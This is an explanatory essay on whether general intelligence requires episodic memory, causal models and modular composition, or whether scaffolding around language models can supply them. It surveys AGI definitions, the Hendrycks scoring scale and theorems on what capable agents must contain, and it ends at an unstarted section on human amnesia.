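# Are episodic memory and causal reasoning necessary for general intelligence, or can scaffolding supply them?

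## The claim, the replies and the terms they turn on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence is roughly as broad as a human's, unlike a chess program or a translation tool, which does one thing. Researchers disagree about whether the dominant approach to AI, training large language models on vast amounts of text, can produce one. One long-running objection is that general intelligence needs faculties these models lack: a lasting memory of particular events, a grasp of cause and effect, and an ability to combine known parts in new ways. People who make this objection usually add that larger models will not acquire these faculties either. Others answer that ordinary software wrapped around a model can supply them, or that models do acquire them with enough training.

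### Models, scaffolds and the three faculties

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in stretches of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Scaling means training with more weights, more text and more computing power. The developer normally stops changing the weights once training ends, so conversations with users do not alter them.

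Anything else that influences the model's answer must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time. If a user states a rule at the start of a conversation and the model follows it later, the model's behaviour has changed without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The rule does not carry over to a new conversation.

Most products combine a model with a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and decides what it sees at each step. Here, "system" means the model together with its scaffold. *AUGUSTUS* (2025) treats an assistant's context window as the counterpart of human working memory and adds two databases as long-term memory. One holds the complete log of past conversations, and the other holds concepts linked to the conversations in which they came up. The system can therefore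 remember yesterday, although the model inside it cannot. What the scaffold keeps can also make a large difference to performance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that one unchanged model scored 62.7 per cent on the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold discarded its reasoning after each move and 99.9 per cent when the scaffold kept it.

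Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, including their time, place and circumstances. Semantic memory is memory of general facts, apart from when or how one learned them. The psychologist Endel Tulving drew the distinction in a 1972 chapter, *Episodic and semantic memory*. A woman uses episodic memory when she recalls that her kitchen pipe burst last January, on the night her brother was staying, and semantic memory when she recalls that water expands when it freezes. A language model's weights hold a great deal of semantic memory, because its training text is full of general facts, but they cannot hold last night's conversation, because training ended before it took place.

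A causal model describes which variables influence which, in a form that lets one compute the effects of an intervention. A barometer needle drops before a storm, so a low needle is good evidence of rain, but anyone with a causal model of the weather knows that pushing the needle down will not cause rain. P(rain | needle low) is therefore high, while P(rain | do(needle low)) equals P(rain), where do(...) marks a variable that somebody has set from outside. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this notation, ranks causal questions in three levels: observing, intervening, and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

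Modular composition is solving a new problem by combining separately learned parts or steps. A cook who learned custard from one recipe and pastry from another can make a custard tart without a recipe for it.

### The claim

Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) make one of the broadest versions of the claim in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*. They argue that next-token prediction captures the surface patterns of language but gives a model no grounded picture of the physical world or of causes. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, in their view refines its behaviour without adding new mechanisms. Enlarging the model does not help either, they say, because the network still has no built-in bias towards structured reasoning and no support for persistent memory. They call these problems "architectural, not parametric", meaning that the limits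 come from the network's design and not from its parameters, or weights. They conclude that scaling alone "yields diminishing returns" and cannot achieve AGI.

The paper is a survey, and here it cites earlier work rather than reporting an experiment. It considered GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3, which are well behind the models of late 2026, but if the defect lies in the design, later models of the same design should share it. This inference is strong for memory, because it follows almost directly from the weights staying fixed after training. It is much weaker for causal reasoning, because nothing in a neural network's architecture obviously prevents it from learning to compute the effects of interventions. Researchers have to test whether it does.

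Other versions of the claim name different missing pieces. The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* lists causal reasoning, persistent memory and the transfer of knowledge between domains. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, lists continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill after deployment without losing what the system had before), hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, stresses the lack of a world model, meaning whatever lets an agent predict the results of its actions. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites him among the researchers who think that an intuitive grasp of the physical world may need more fundamental advances. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls storing long-term memories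 "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". Its co-authors include two prominent critics of current systems, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Nearly all of these accounts include lasting memory, or the continual learning that depends on it, but only some name causal reasoning. They tend to include composition under broader terms such as generalization, although Qureshi and colleagues do speak of generalizing in a "compositional manner". So the evidence may well differ for each faculty, and a reader can accept the claim about memory without accepting it about causal reasoning.

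### The two replies

The first reply comes from people who build scaffolds, mostly in the form of working systems. A typical example is *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), a paper on a memory program for AI agents. It compares a fairly small model that has the entire conversation history in its context window with the same model using a separate memory layer. The model did better on every type of question with the memory layer, and the paper credits that layer for the improvement, as opposed to "frontier-scale parameters alone". *PRO-LONG* (2026) extends the argument from memory to modelling and planning. Its scaffold keeps a lossless record of a long task. The models working inside it write code that represents how a game changes from one move to the next, then search that code for a plan. The code is an explicit model of what follows from an action, and it is stored outside the weights.

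Qureshi and colleagues also take this side. To address the architectural limits, they propose retrieval from outside stores, planning, tools and teams of specialized modules, and they list episodic memory retrieval among the things such modular designs make possible. They cite Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a program has the model propose several lines of reasoning, evaluate them and backtrack from the bad ones. It raised GPT-4's success on a combinatorial puzzle from 4 to 74 per cent. They still call such techniques transitional. But they object to scaling the model by itself, and quoting their phrase "architectural, not parametric" against scaffolded systems overlooks that they propose such systems themselves.

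The other reply is that the faculties emerge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives a general argument for this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026). He says that to do the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word well, a model has to acquire considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that once it has mastered language, people can ask an open-ended range of things of it. He and Peter Norvig argued on these grounds in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. Agüera y Arcas also relies on scaffolds, adding that today's models can call on other computational modules where they are weak. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

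Khoja and Hiscott expect only some faculties to emerge. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can judge if the events in a video are physically possible. But they would not be surprised if ordinary engineering fixed this, because general progress tends to improve many abilities together. They are less optimistic about long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024.

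They are right to separate the two. Training before deployment cannot put into the weights an event that happens afterwards. The claim that memory will emerge with scale can mean at most that the model will get better at using what is in its context window, or that developers will let the weights change during use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions both possibilities in a remark that Khoja and Hiscott quote, and the choice between them is central to the dispute over continual learning.

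### Four readings of "necessary"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "necessary". Someone who says a faculty is necessary for general intelligence may mean any of the following.

- **True by definition.** Having the faculty is part of what the speaker means by general intelligence, so a machine without it does not qualify, whatever it can do.
- **Required for the behaviour.** No machine could do all that a generally intelligent agent does unless some part of it did this faculty's work.
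- **Required inside the weights.** The faculty has to lie in the trained network itself, because a database or a separate program would not count, or would not work well enough.
- **Required in explicit form.** The machine must have a record or a model that one can inspect and compute with, such as a dated diary or a diagram of causes. Regularities that show up only in its behaviour are not enough.

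The blog post *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Suppose Anna thinks this robot cannot do its job, because it will drown one plant and let another dry out, so memory is required for the behaviour. She can still deny that memory is required inside the weights, because the robot could look up what it needs to know in a dated list on its disk. Her friend Ben thinks a list is not enough. He says a good gardener has a feel for each plant that builds up over many weeks and that nobody could write down, and that only a change in the network could capture it. Ben therefore thinks memory is required inside the weights and denies that it is required in explicit form.

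One could also challenge Anna's starting point. A robot with a moisture sensor can water the plants correctly without memory, because it can measure how dry the soil is. But the sensor can't help if the owner asks whether the robot watered the fern before or after she moved it. Whether a faculty is necessary therefore depends on the behaviour in question, and for general intelligence the list of behaviours is very long and nobody agrees on it.

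The requirement that a faculty be inside the weights is also in tension with the requirement that it be explicit. A file of notes is explicit but sits outside the network. A habit learned in training is in the weights, but an observer can usually only infer it from what the model does. Neither a standard scaffold nor a standard network meets both requirements.

### When the definition settles the answer

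If general intelligence is defined to include a faculty, no experiment can show that the faculty is unnecessary, and one can only dispute the definition. The most detailed definition available, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is of this kind. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, into ten abilities worth ten points each. A score of 100 means AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

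| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The tests resemble what people ordinarily expect of a colleague. The examiner introduces fictional people, teaches a cipher or shows a film, then asks about the material after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools off.

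Under these rules any model with fixed weights would score zero, however capable it was, so the zero measures very little. A new session starts with an empty context window, the weights have not changed since training, and with tools off nothing from the old session can reach the new one. The rule's example of an external tool is internet search, and it is unclear whether a store of notes built into the product would also count. If it does, the scoring excludes memory outside the model before anyone runs a test.

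Hendrycks and colleagues are strict because they think "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, create a brittle illusion of generality. Their main example is the use of enormous context windows in place of long-term memory, which they call inefficient and expensive and expect to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another is retrieval from outside documents, which they think hides the absence of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A scaffold that handled months of work without trouble would refute their prediction about performance, but not their view of what counts as memory.

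The scale is also an odd way to measure the three faculties in question. Episodic memory in Tulving's sense appears as "episodic context recall", the ability to say what happened, where, when and how. It is worth one point in a hundred, so a system could score 99 without it. None of the ten abilities is called causal reasoning. The scale tests it indirectly, through common-sense questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or by asking whether a video is physically plausible. Composition has no heading of its own either, though planning (one point) draws on it.

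Critics soon questioned the weighting. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere, and he describes context windows and retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the published figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so that one score near zero greatly lowers the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 per cent on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, while their geometric mean is strictly 0 because one of them is 0. The published geometric mean is 1.9, obtained by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system with 90 points and no memory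 storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

Neither rescoring uses new data. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figure of 57 describes a model more than a year old. Khoja, a co-author, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. In a note attached to a later posting of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he gave no new scores. To pass 95, a system has to earn more than half the points for memory storage even if it is perfect at everything else, so his forecast is partly a prediction that somebody will solve memory storage.

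A more basic worry is that the list of abilities is taken from people. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this on the ground that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. But abilities that can be separated in humans may not be separable in machines. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, whereas language models, according to Agüera y Arcas, show no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. A group at Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also works from human psychology and arrives at ten faculties, but commits itself to less. In the public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) say only that they "hypothesize" these abilities will be important, and they describe memory as "storing and retrieving information over time", which a database can do.

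Definitions based on economic output do not require any particular faculty. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, uses a similar definition. Under these definitions, a scaffold counts as much as the model does, since an employer does not care where the memory is stored. Memory may still turn out to be necessary in practice, because a great deal of paid work depends on weeks of accumulated context. Hendrycks and colleagues expect long context windows to fail at such work. If they are wrong, a system could do most paid work and still score no more than 90 on their scale, provided its notes count as an external tool. They would not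 see this as a contradiction, because they say their definition concerns human-level AI and not "economy-level AI".

Forecasts vary widely with the definition used. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. *La AGI ha llegado* (Expansión, 2026) reports that after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI was here, Marcus complained in September 2026 that such announcements confuse the debate when nobody first defines the term. Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

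## What theorems say a capable agent must contain

An engineer can show that memory helps a machine by adding some and measuring the improvement. Showing that no machine could do without memory is harder, because it means ruling out designs nobody has built. Since 2024 several researchers have tried to do this with mathematical proofs. They assume only that an agent performs well on a certain family of tasks, then show that its choices reveal a model of its environment, however the agent is built. Their theorems deal fairly directly with causal knowledge and memory, and much less with modular composition.

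In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Their result, now called the Good Regulator theorem, seemed to prove that a machine needs an internal model of its surroundings to act intelligently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could do without one by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model.

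Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title suggests. On their reading, it shows that under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible responds to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed pattern of responses as the model. But the response may be the same for every state. For example, a heater that stays on all year may keep a hut in Antarctica as warm as any heater could, and it would count as a model of the hut by this standard.

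The newer proofs avoid the problem by varying the goals, so that no single response does well on all of them.

### How a bet reveals a probability

These proofs measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent. Most use relative regret, 1 − V/V*, where V is the probability that the agent reaches a goal and V* is the probability that the best possible agent would reach it. An agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time when 90 per cent is possible has a regret of 0.1. A regret bound guarantees that regret stays below some number δ.

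Suppose a robot lives in a house with a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An observer wants to find out whether the robot knows this, but she can only give it goals and watch what it does. She tells it to raise one arm and then push the door ten times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

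When k is 2, the right arm is almost certain to win. As the observer repeats the offer with higher values of k, the right arm becomes a worse bet, and at some point a good robot switches to the left. The chance of more than six openings in ten is 0.65, and the chance of more than seven is 0.38, so the switch should come at k = 7. It would come there only if the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. The observer can therefore estimate the probability from the robot's choices alone, and more closely with more pushes.

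A robot that makes mistakes may not switch bets at exactly the right value of k. Near that value the two bets are almost equally good, so a wrong choice adds little regret, and a robot with low regret can still make it. Further away a wrong choice adds much more, so a robot with low regret can't make it often. The regret bound therefore limits the switch to a range of values of k, and the probability to an interval.

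The observer can do the same for every state of the house, every action and every outcome. This gives her a table of transition probabilities, which are the chances of each outcome after each action in each state. The table is a world model, and the robot's choices determine it to within some error.

### Knowing what one's actions do

Richens and Abel's group turned this idea into a theorem about agents that pursue goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent sees its state completely, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. For every goal up to a certain depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where depth is the number of sub-goals that have to be achieved in order. Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that an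 observer extracts from the agent's choices. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101. The probability inferred from the agent's choices could therefore be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74 at depth 11, but must be between about 0.43 and 0.57 at depth 101.

Greater goal depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if this holds for goals of depth 1,001, the error bound is still about 0.07. The theorem implies much less knowledge of rare events. If a transition has probability 0.01, δ = 0.1 and the depth is 101, the error bound is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the transition can happen at all.

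Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on random experience, and agents given more of it could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The error in the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Good average performance was apparently enough for the extraction to work, at least in a world this simple.

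The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If a robot has one try at opening a door and can either push or pull, it needs to know only which is more likely to work. It will push whether the chances of success for pushing and pulling are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.5, so an observer who sees it push can't tell these cases apart. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, because the same policy can be optimal for immediate goals whatever value a given probability takes. An agent with a goal of many steps has to weigh one uncertain sequence against another, so the sizes of the probabilities matter as well as which is larger.

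The original theorem considers an agent that can handle every goal up to depth n, which is an enormous number of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses much simpler ones. For example, the agent might choose between three openings of the door in a row and a single failure. If it prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings, then the probability p that a push opens the door must be between 68 and 72 per cent, because p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

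### Knowing what causes what

A table of each action's outcomes contains some causal knowledge but is not a full causal model. An earlier theorem, which varies the environment instead of the goal, comes closer to showing that a capable agent must contain such a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision based on what it observes. For example, it might read a barometer each morning and decide whether to take an umbrella. A low needle usually accompanies rain, but this would also be true if the needle caused the rain. Now suppose somebody glues the needle to "low" and the agent knows it. If the needle causes rain, the agent should take the umbrella every day. If the needle doesn't affect the weather, the agent should ignore it and go by how often it usually rains. The decisions of an agent that chooses well both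 with and without the glue therefore show whether the needle causes rain.

The theorem generalizes this to a large set of changes, which Richens and Everitt call local interventions. A local intervention alters one variable by a rule that does not depend on the others. It may fix the variable at some value, add a constant to it or reverse it. The set also contains mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability r and another otherwise. By varying r, an observer finds the value of r at which the agent's best decision changes, as she did with the switching point for the door. If the agent decides optimally under all these changes, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence how well the decision turns out. That model consists of the diagram of which variable affects which and the probabilities attached to it.

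If the agent has some regret, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. Regret is the difference in expected utility (how good the result is on average) between the best decisions and the agent's. When regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it, and the model may leave out weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, a variable might affect how much the weather varies but not its average, in a problem where only the average matters. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out low-regret decisions after the environment changes. So under their assumptions, an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for making such decisions.

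But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines how well it does, which excludes most of what people mean by acting. Diagnosing a disease and labelling a photograph meet this condition, and so does taking an umbrella, because it doesn't change the weather. The theorem doesn't cover agents that change the situation they are judged on, for example by pushing a door or watering a plant.

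The 2025 theorem covers agents that act on their surroundings, but it requires less causal knowledge of them. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the transition table gives the agent P(next state | state, do(action)), which belongs to the second level of Pearl's ranking. The agent may still not know how variables influence each other within a single moment. For example, it could know how tomorrow's air pressure and needle position depend on today's and on its own actions without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse. Richens and colleagues infer that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires causal models should therefore specify which of these abilities they mean.

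*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that neither kind of success in an unchanged environment requires an agent to know counterfactuals, the third level of the ranking. The proof uses two imaginary worlds, illustrated here with patients and a pill. In both worlds, the recovery rate is 50% with the pill and 50% without it. In one world, the pill does nothing, and the same people recover either way. In the other, half of the people recover only with the pill and the rest only without it.

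A patient who recovered without the pill would also have recovered with it in the world where the pill does nothing, but not in the other world. Yet every experiment that gives the pill to some people and withholds it from others has the same expected result in both worlds. An agent may therefore know the effects of its actions perfectly and still be unable to tell whether this patient would have recovered with the pill. This ignorance disappears only if the environment has no randomness, because then knowing what each action leads to also settles what it would have led to.

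Counterfactual knowledge would therefore not help an agent reach any goal of the kind these theorems consider, because each action gives the same chances of each outcome in both worlds. Anyone who thinks general intelligence needs counterfactual reasoning must point to other tasks, such as explaining an accident or assigning blame for it, or include counterfactual reasoning in the definition of general intelligence.

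### When the agent cannot see everything

An agent that sees the complete state of its environment doesn't need to remember anything about it. Memory matters when two different pasts lead to the same observation. Richens and colleagues left this case open, and two papers from 2026 address it differently.

Cifuentes keeps the same kind of goals and proves that an observer can still extract the transition probabilities, even if the agent sees only part of its state and chooses partly at random. He requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or choice can reach half the best possible success without knowing anything. The result, which he calls somewhat counterintuitive, holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent.

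This is because Cifuentes's goals refer to the hidden states themselves, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. In his proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start, then wanders at random until it has passed through the required states, which works because there is no deadline. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. His theorem therefore tells us little about remembering, since the agent needs a fact about the environment before it starts but can forget everything that happens after that.

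In Nayebi's tasks, an agent with a history of observations and actions bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. Suppose a home robot put its owner's keys in the left-hand drawer yesterday. The kitchen would look the same now if it had put them in the right-hand drawer, because both drawers are shut. The robot has to bet on whether it will see the keys when it opens the left-hand drawer. Since the owner sometimes moves her keys, the chance is 0.9 if the robot put them in the left-hand drawer and 0.1 if it put them in the right-hand one.

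If the robot's memory does not distinguish these histories, the robot has to bet the same way after both. Whether it bets yes, bets no or tosses a coin, its average chance of winning is 0.5, when it could have been 0.9. The average regret for the pair is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

Nayebi's theorem states this generally. Let γ be the margin by which the correct bet beats an even chance in each history, which is 0.4 for the keys. Let q be how often the evaluation presents such a case, meaning two histories that look the same now, that the agent's memory merges, and that call for opposite bets with at least this margin. Then:

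average regret ≥ q · c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

For γ = 0.4, c(γ) is about 0.89. If q = 0.3, the average regret is at least about 0.13, even if the agent does everything else perfectly. An agent with lower average regret on this evaluation must have a memory that distinguishes more of these histories.

The theorem doesn't cover histories that differ only in ways that never affect a bet. An observer also can't use it to work out exactly what the agent expects, because an agent that gives the keys a 60 per cent chance of being in the left-hand drawer bets the same way as one that gives them 90 per cent. To tell them apart, the observer has to offer a choice between betting on the drawer and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret on these choices also reveals the probabilities it assigns.

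Some tasks provably require memory, but the proof does not show that they require episodic memory. To win the bet, the robot needs to retain only that the keys are in the left-hand drawer, which is closer to semantic memory. It can forget that it put them there yesterday afternoon while the owner was on the telephone. A family of tests could require more if it included questions about when things happened, in what order and who was present. The agent would have to retain another distinction to answer each such question, and an agent that did well on enough of them would hold the content of an episodic memory. But since Nayebi's tests are bets on future observations, a question about the past counts only if something the agent has yet to see will settle it, such as a dated photograph.

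Another of Nayebi's results concerns lasting conditions, which he calls regimes. If the owner is on holiday, the keys are probably not in the house at all, and the robot may need to remember the holiday for two weeks although nothing in the kitchen shows it. An agent can have low regret only if its memory tracks the regime wherever the regime reverses a confident bet. Nayebi compares these lasting variables to emotions because they influence many decisions at once, but he presents this as a claim about how the agent functions, not what it feels.

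### Would a notebook count?

Nayebi's definition of memory does not depend on where the memory is stored, although he often describes it as internal. He writes it as M = f(h), where h is the agent's history and f is any function. The one requirement is that the agent's bets depend on h only through M. The contents of a notebook can meet this requirement as well as the state of a neural network can, though this is an inference from his definition, since he does not discuss external memory.

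Suppose first that the agent is the whole system, including a scaffold that keeps notes. Yesterday the scaffold wrote "keys in left-hand drawer", and today it adds this note to the model's context window before the model bets. The note is a function of the history and the bet depends on the note, so the system has the memory that the theorem requires. The model's weights did not change, but the proof does not require them to.

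Alternatively, suppose the agent is the model alone. The notebook is then part of its environment, and a page the model reads is an observation. The theorem compares histories that end in the same observation. Once the model has read the page, the two histories end in different observations, so it can tell them apart without any memory of its own. Under either definition of the agent, the theorem does not show that memory has to be in the weights.

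A notebook is enough only if the scaffold recorded the line about the keys at the time and puts it in front of the model when it bets. If the scaffold shortens yesterday's record to "tidied the kitchen", or fetches the wrong page, the system treats the two histories as the same and incurs the same regret as a robot with no memory. The theorem does not show whether actual scaffolds keep and fetch the right things.

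The inference also doesn't refute Ben's view that a gardener's feel for a plant is more than anyone could write in a list. If he is right, a written list would lose some distinction that matters for the plant, and regret would be higher as a result. But the theorem doesn't establish whether he is right. He would have to show that notes of a practical length can't capture certain distinctions, or that a model with fixed weights can't use those distinctions after reading the notes.

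### Separate parts or preserved distinctions

Nayebi's abstract also lists modularity among the properties an agent must have to perform well, but the result is weaker than the claim that general intelligence has to be built from separate, reusable parts.

He considers tests that fall into separate blocks, such as one about the kitchen and another about the garden. If the agent's average regret over all the tests is low, then within each block its memory can merge only a limited share of the histories that call for opposite bets. The limit is 2 × (average regret) / (p · c(γ)), where p is the block's share of the tests. The proof applies the memory theorem to each block and uses the fact that no block can contribute more regret than the total.

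With an average regret of 0.02 and γ = 0.4, the limit for a block that makes up half of the tests is 0.09, so the memory must keep nearly all of the important distinctions in that block. For a block that makes up a tenth of the tests, the limit is 0.45. An agent can therefore have low average regret while confusing a large part of what matters in a rarely tested area.

The theorem does not require memory to have separate parts for the kitchen and the garden. A single record that preserves both sets of distinctions satisfies it, as does a network in which every unit contributes to both. Nayebi's term "informational modularity" is fair if it means that the information for every block must be present. In his discussion, he also predicts that capable systems will develop "modular specialization", which the proof does not establish. Separate parts may well be easier to learn or repair, but the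 theorem does not cover how easily a memory is learned or repaired.

It also does not cover whether an agent can combine what it knows about two blocks. A robot might do well on every test about the kitchen and every test about the garden, yet fail to fetch a jug from the kitchen to water a fern in the garden. If that task is not in the evaluation, failing it adds nothing to the regret.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues comes a little closer to composition. For each transition, their proof uses only a small set of simple either-or goals. If an agent can handle these sets, an observer can recover the whole transition table from its choices, and a planner could in principle use that table to work out how to reach any other goal, including goals the agent has never pursued. In that sense, knowledge of separate steps is enough to solve new combinations of them. But the planner may be the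 observer's program and not the agent. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Actual models still need to be tested for the ability to combine known steps, which defenders of the systematicity argument demand.

### From the theorems to the claim

These results partly support the claim that machines need causal models and lasting memory. They go well beyond the Good Regulator theorem by giving a precise sense in which certain behaviour requires certain information, but the claim usually involves more than that.

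The required information covers only what the tasks test, or as Nayebi puts it, "Necessity is task-relative". In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version for agents that need to know only part of their world. An affordance is, roughly, an action that can achieve its purpose in a given situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm next to the block, but not for one across the room. They show that an agent that reliably achieves tasks with affordances has a partial world model, which is accurate for those actions but may be wrong about other actions or omit them. The model's typical error is ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))), where ζ is the regret the agent normally stays within and n is the depth of its tasks. With ζ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.055. Much larger errors become exponentially unlikely if the agent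 exceeds ζ on fewer than half of its tasks.

Khetarpal and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why a partial model can be preferable. A program planned how to rearrange three blocks on a simulated table, using a language model to predict the result of each move. When it considered every move, it found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first proposed only physically possible moves, the program needed an average of 2.75 simulations and finished the task in five steps. The results are averaged over four runs, and the two methods queried the language model about equally often. The experiment did not test the theorem, because they did not extract a world model from an agent's choices. Instead, they included rules about which blocks can move in the language model's instructions, and a search program did the planning. This is an example of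 a scaffold using the knowledge in a language model.

The theorems do not require an explicit model either. An agent could look up its actions in a table that lists the best action for every history and every goal. It would have no regret, and an observer could extract accurate transition probabilities from its choices, but nothing in the agent would make predictions. The table would contain the information, but the observer would have to calculate the model from it. No real agent could store such a table, so real agents probably hold the information in a more compact form, which the theorems do not specify. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither keeps distinctions it does not need, each agent's memory can be translated into the other's. A dated diary and a pattern of activity in a network could therefore be equally good forms of memory.

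Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "No model-free path to general agents", and they take this as a reason to build agents with explicit world models. That recommendation goes further than the proof, which applies to agents of any design. If an ordinary trained network met the regret bound, the theorem would imply that it had already learned an implicit model, though direct evidence of that would have to come from probing trained networks. Richens and colleagues also make an argument about efficiency that does support explicit models. Such models may take less data to learn, and people can inspect them.

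Both sides can therefore cite these theorems. Qureshi and colleagues can say that general intelligence needs knowledge of causes, and they would be right about tasks that involve many steps or changed conditions. People who expect the faculties to emerge can say that training on many varied tasks pushes a model towards this knowledge, which Richens and colleagues suggest as an explanation for unexpected abilities in large models. The theorems don't show whether a language model meets a regret bound on a wide enough range of tasks. Nobody can calculate regret outside small artificial worlds, because the best possible performance can't be calculated there.

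People who build scaffolds can cite these theorems too, because all of the proofs treat the agent as whatever turns observations and goals into actions. If a system keeps its world model in a file of code, as *PRO-LONG*'s does, the whole system's choices reveal that model just as they would if it were in the weights.

The goal-based theorems also have a limit that matters especially for general intelligence, which is that they describe what an agent must know once it is competent and leave out how it became so. In the door experiment, the robot has to bet before its first push, so to do well it must already know the probability. Any agent, however intelligent, would do badly at this in an unfamiliar house. We would ordinarily judge a person there by how quickly she learned about the door and whether she still knew about it a week later. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that cannot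 learn the rules in advance will have to do some of its learning as it acts.

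## Human amnesia and whether an outside memory counts as one's own

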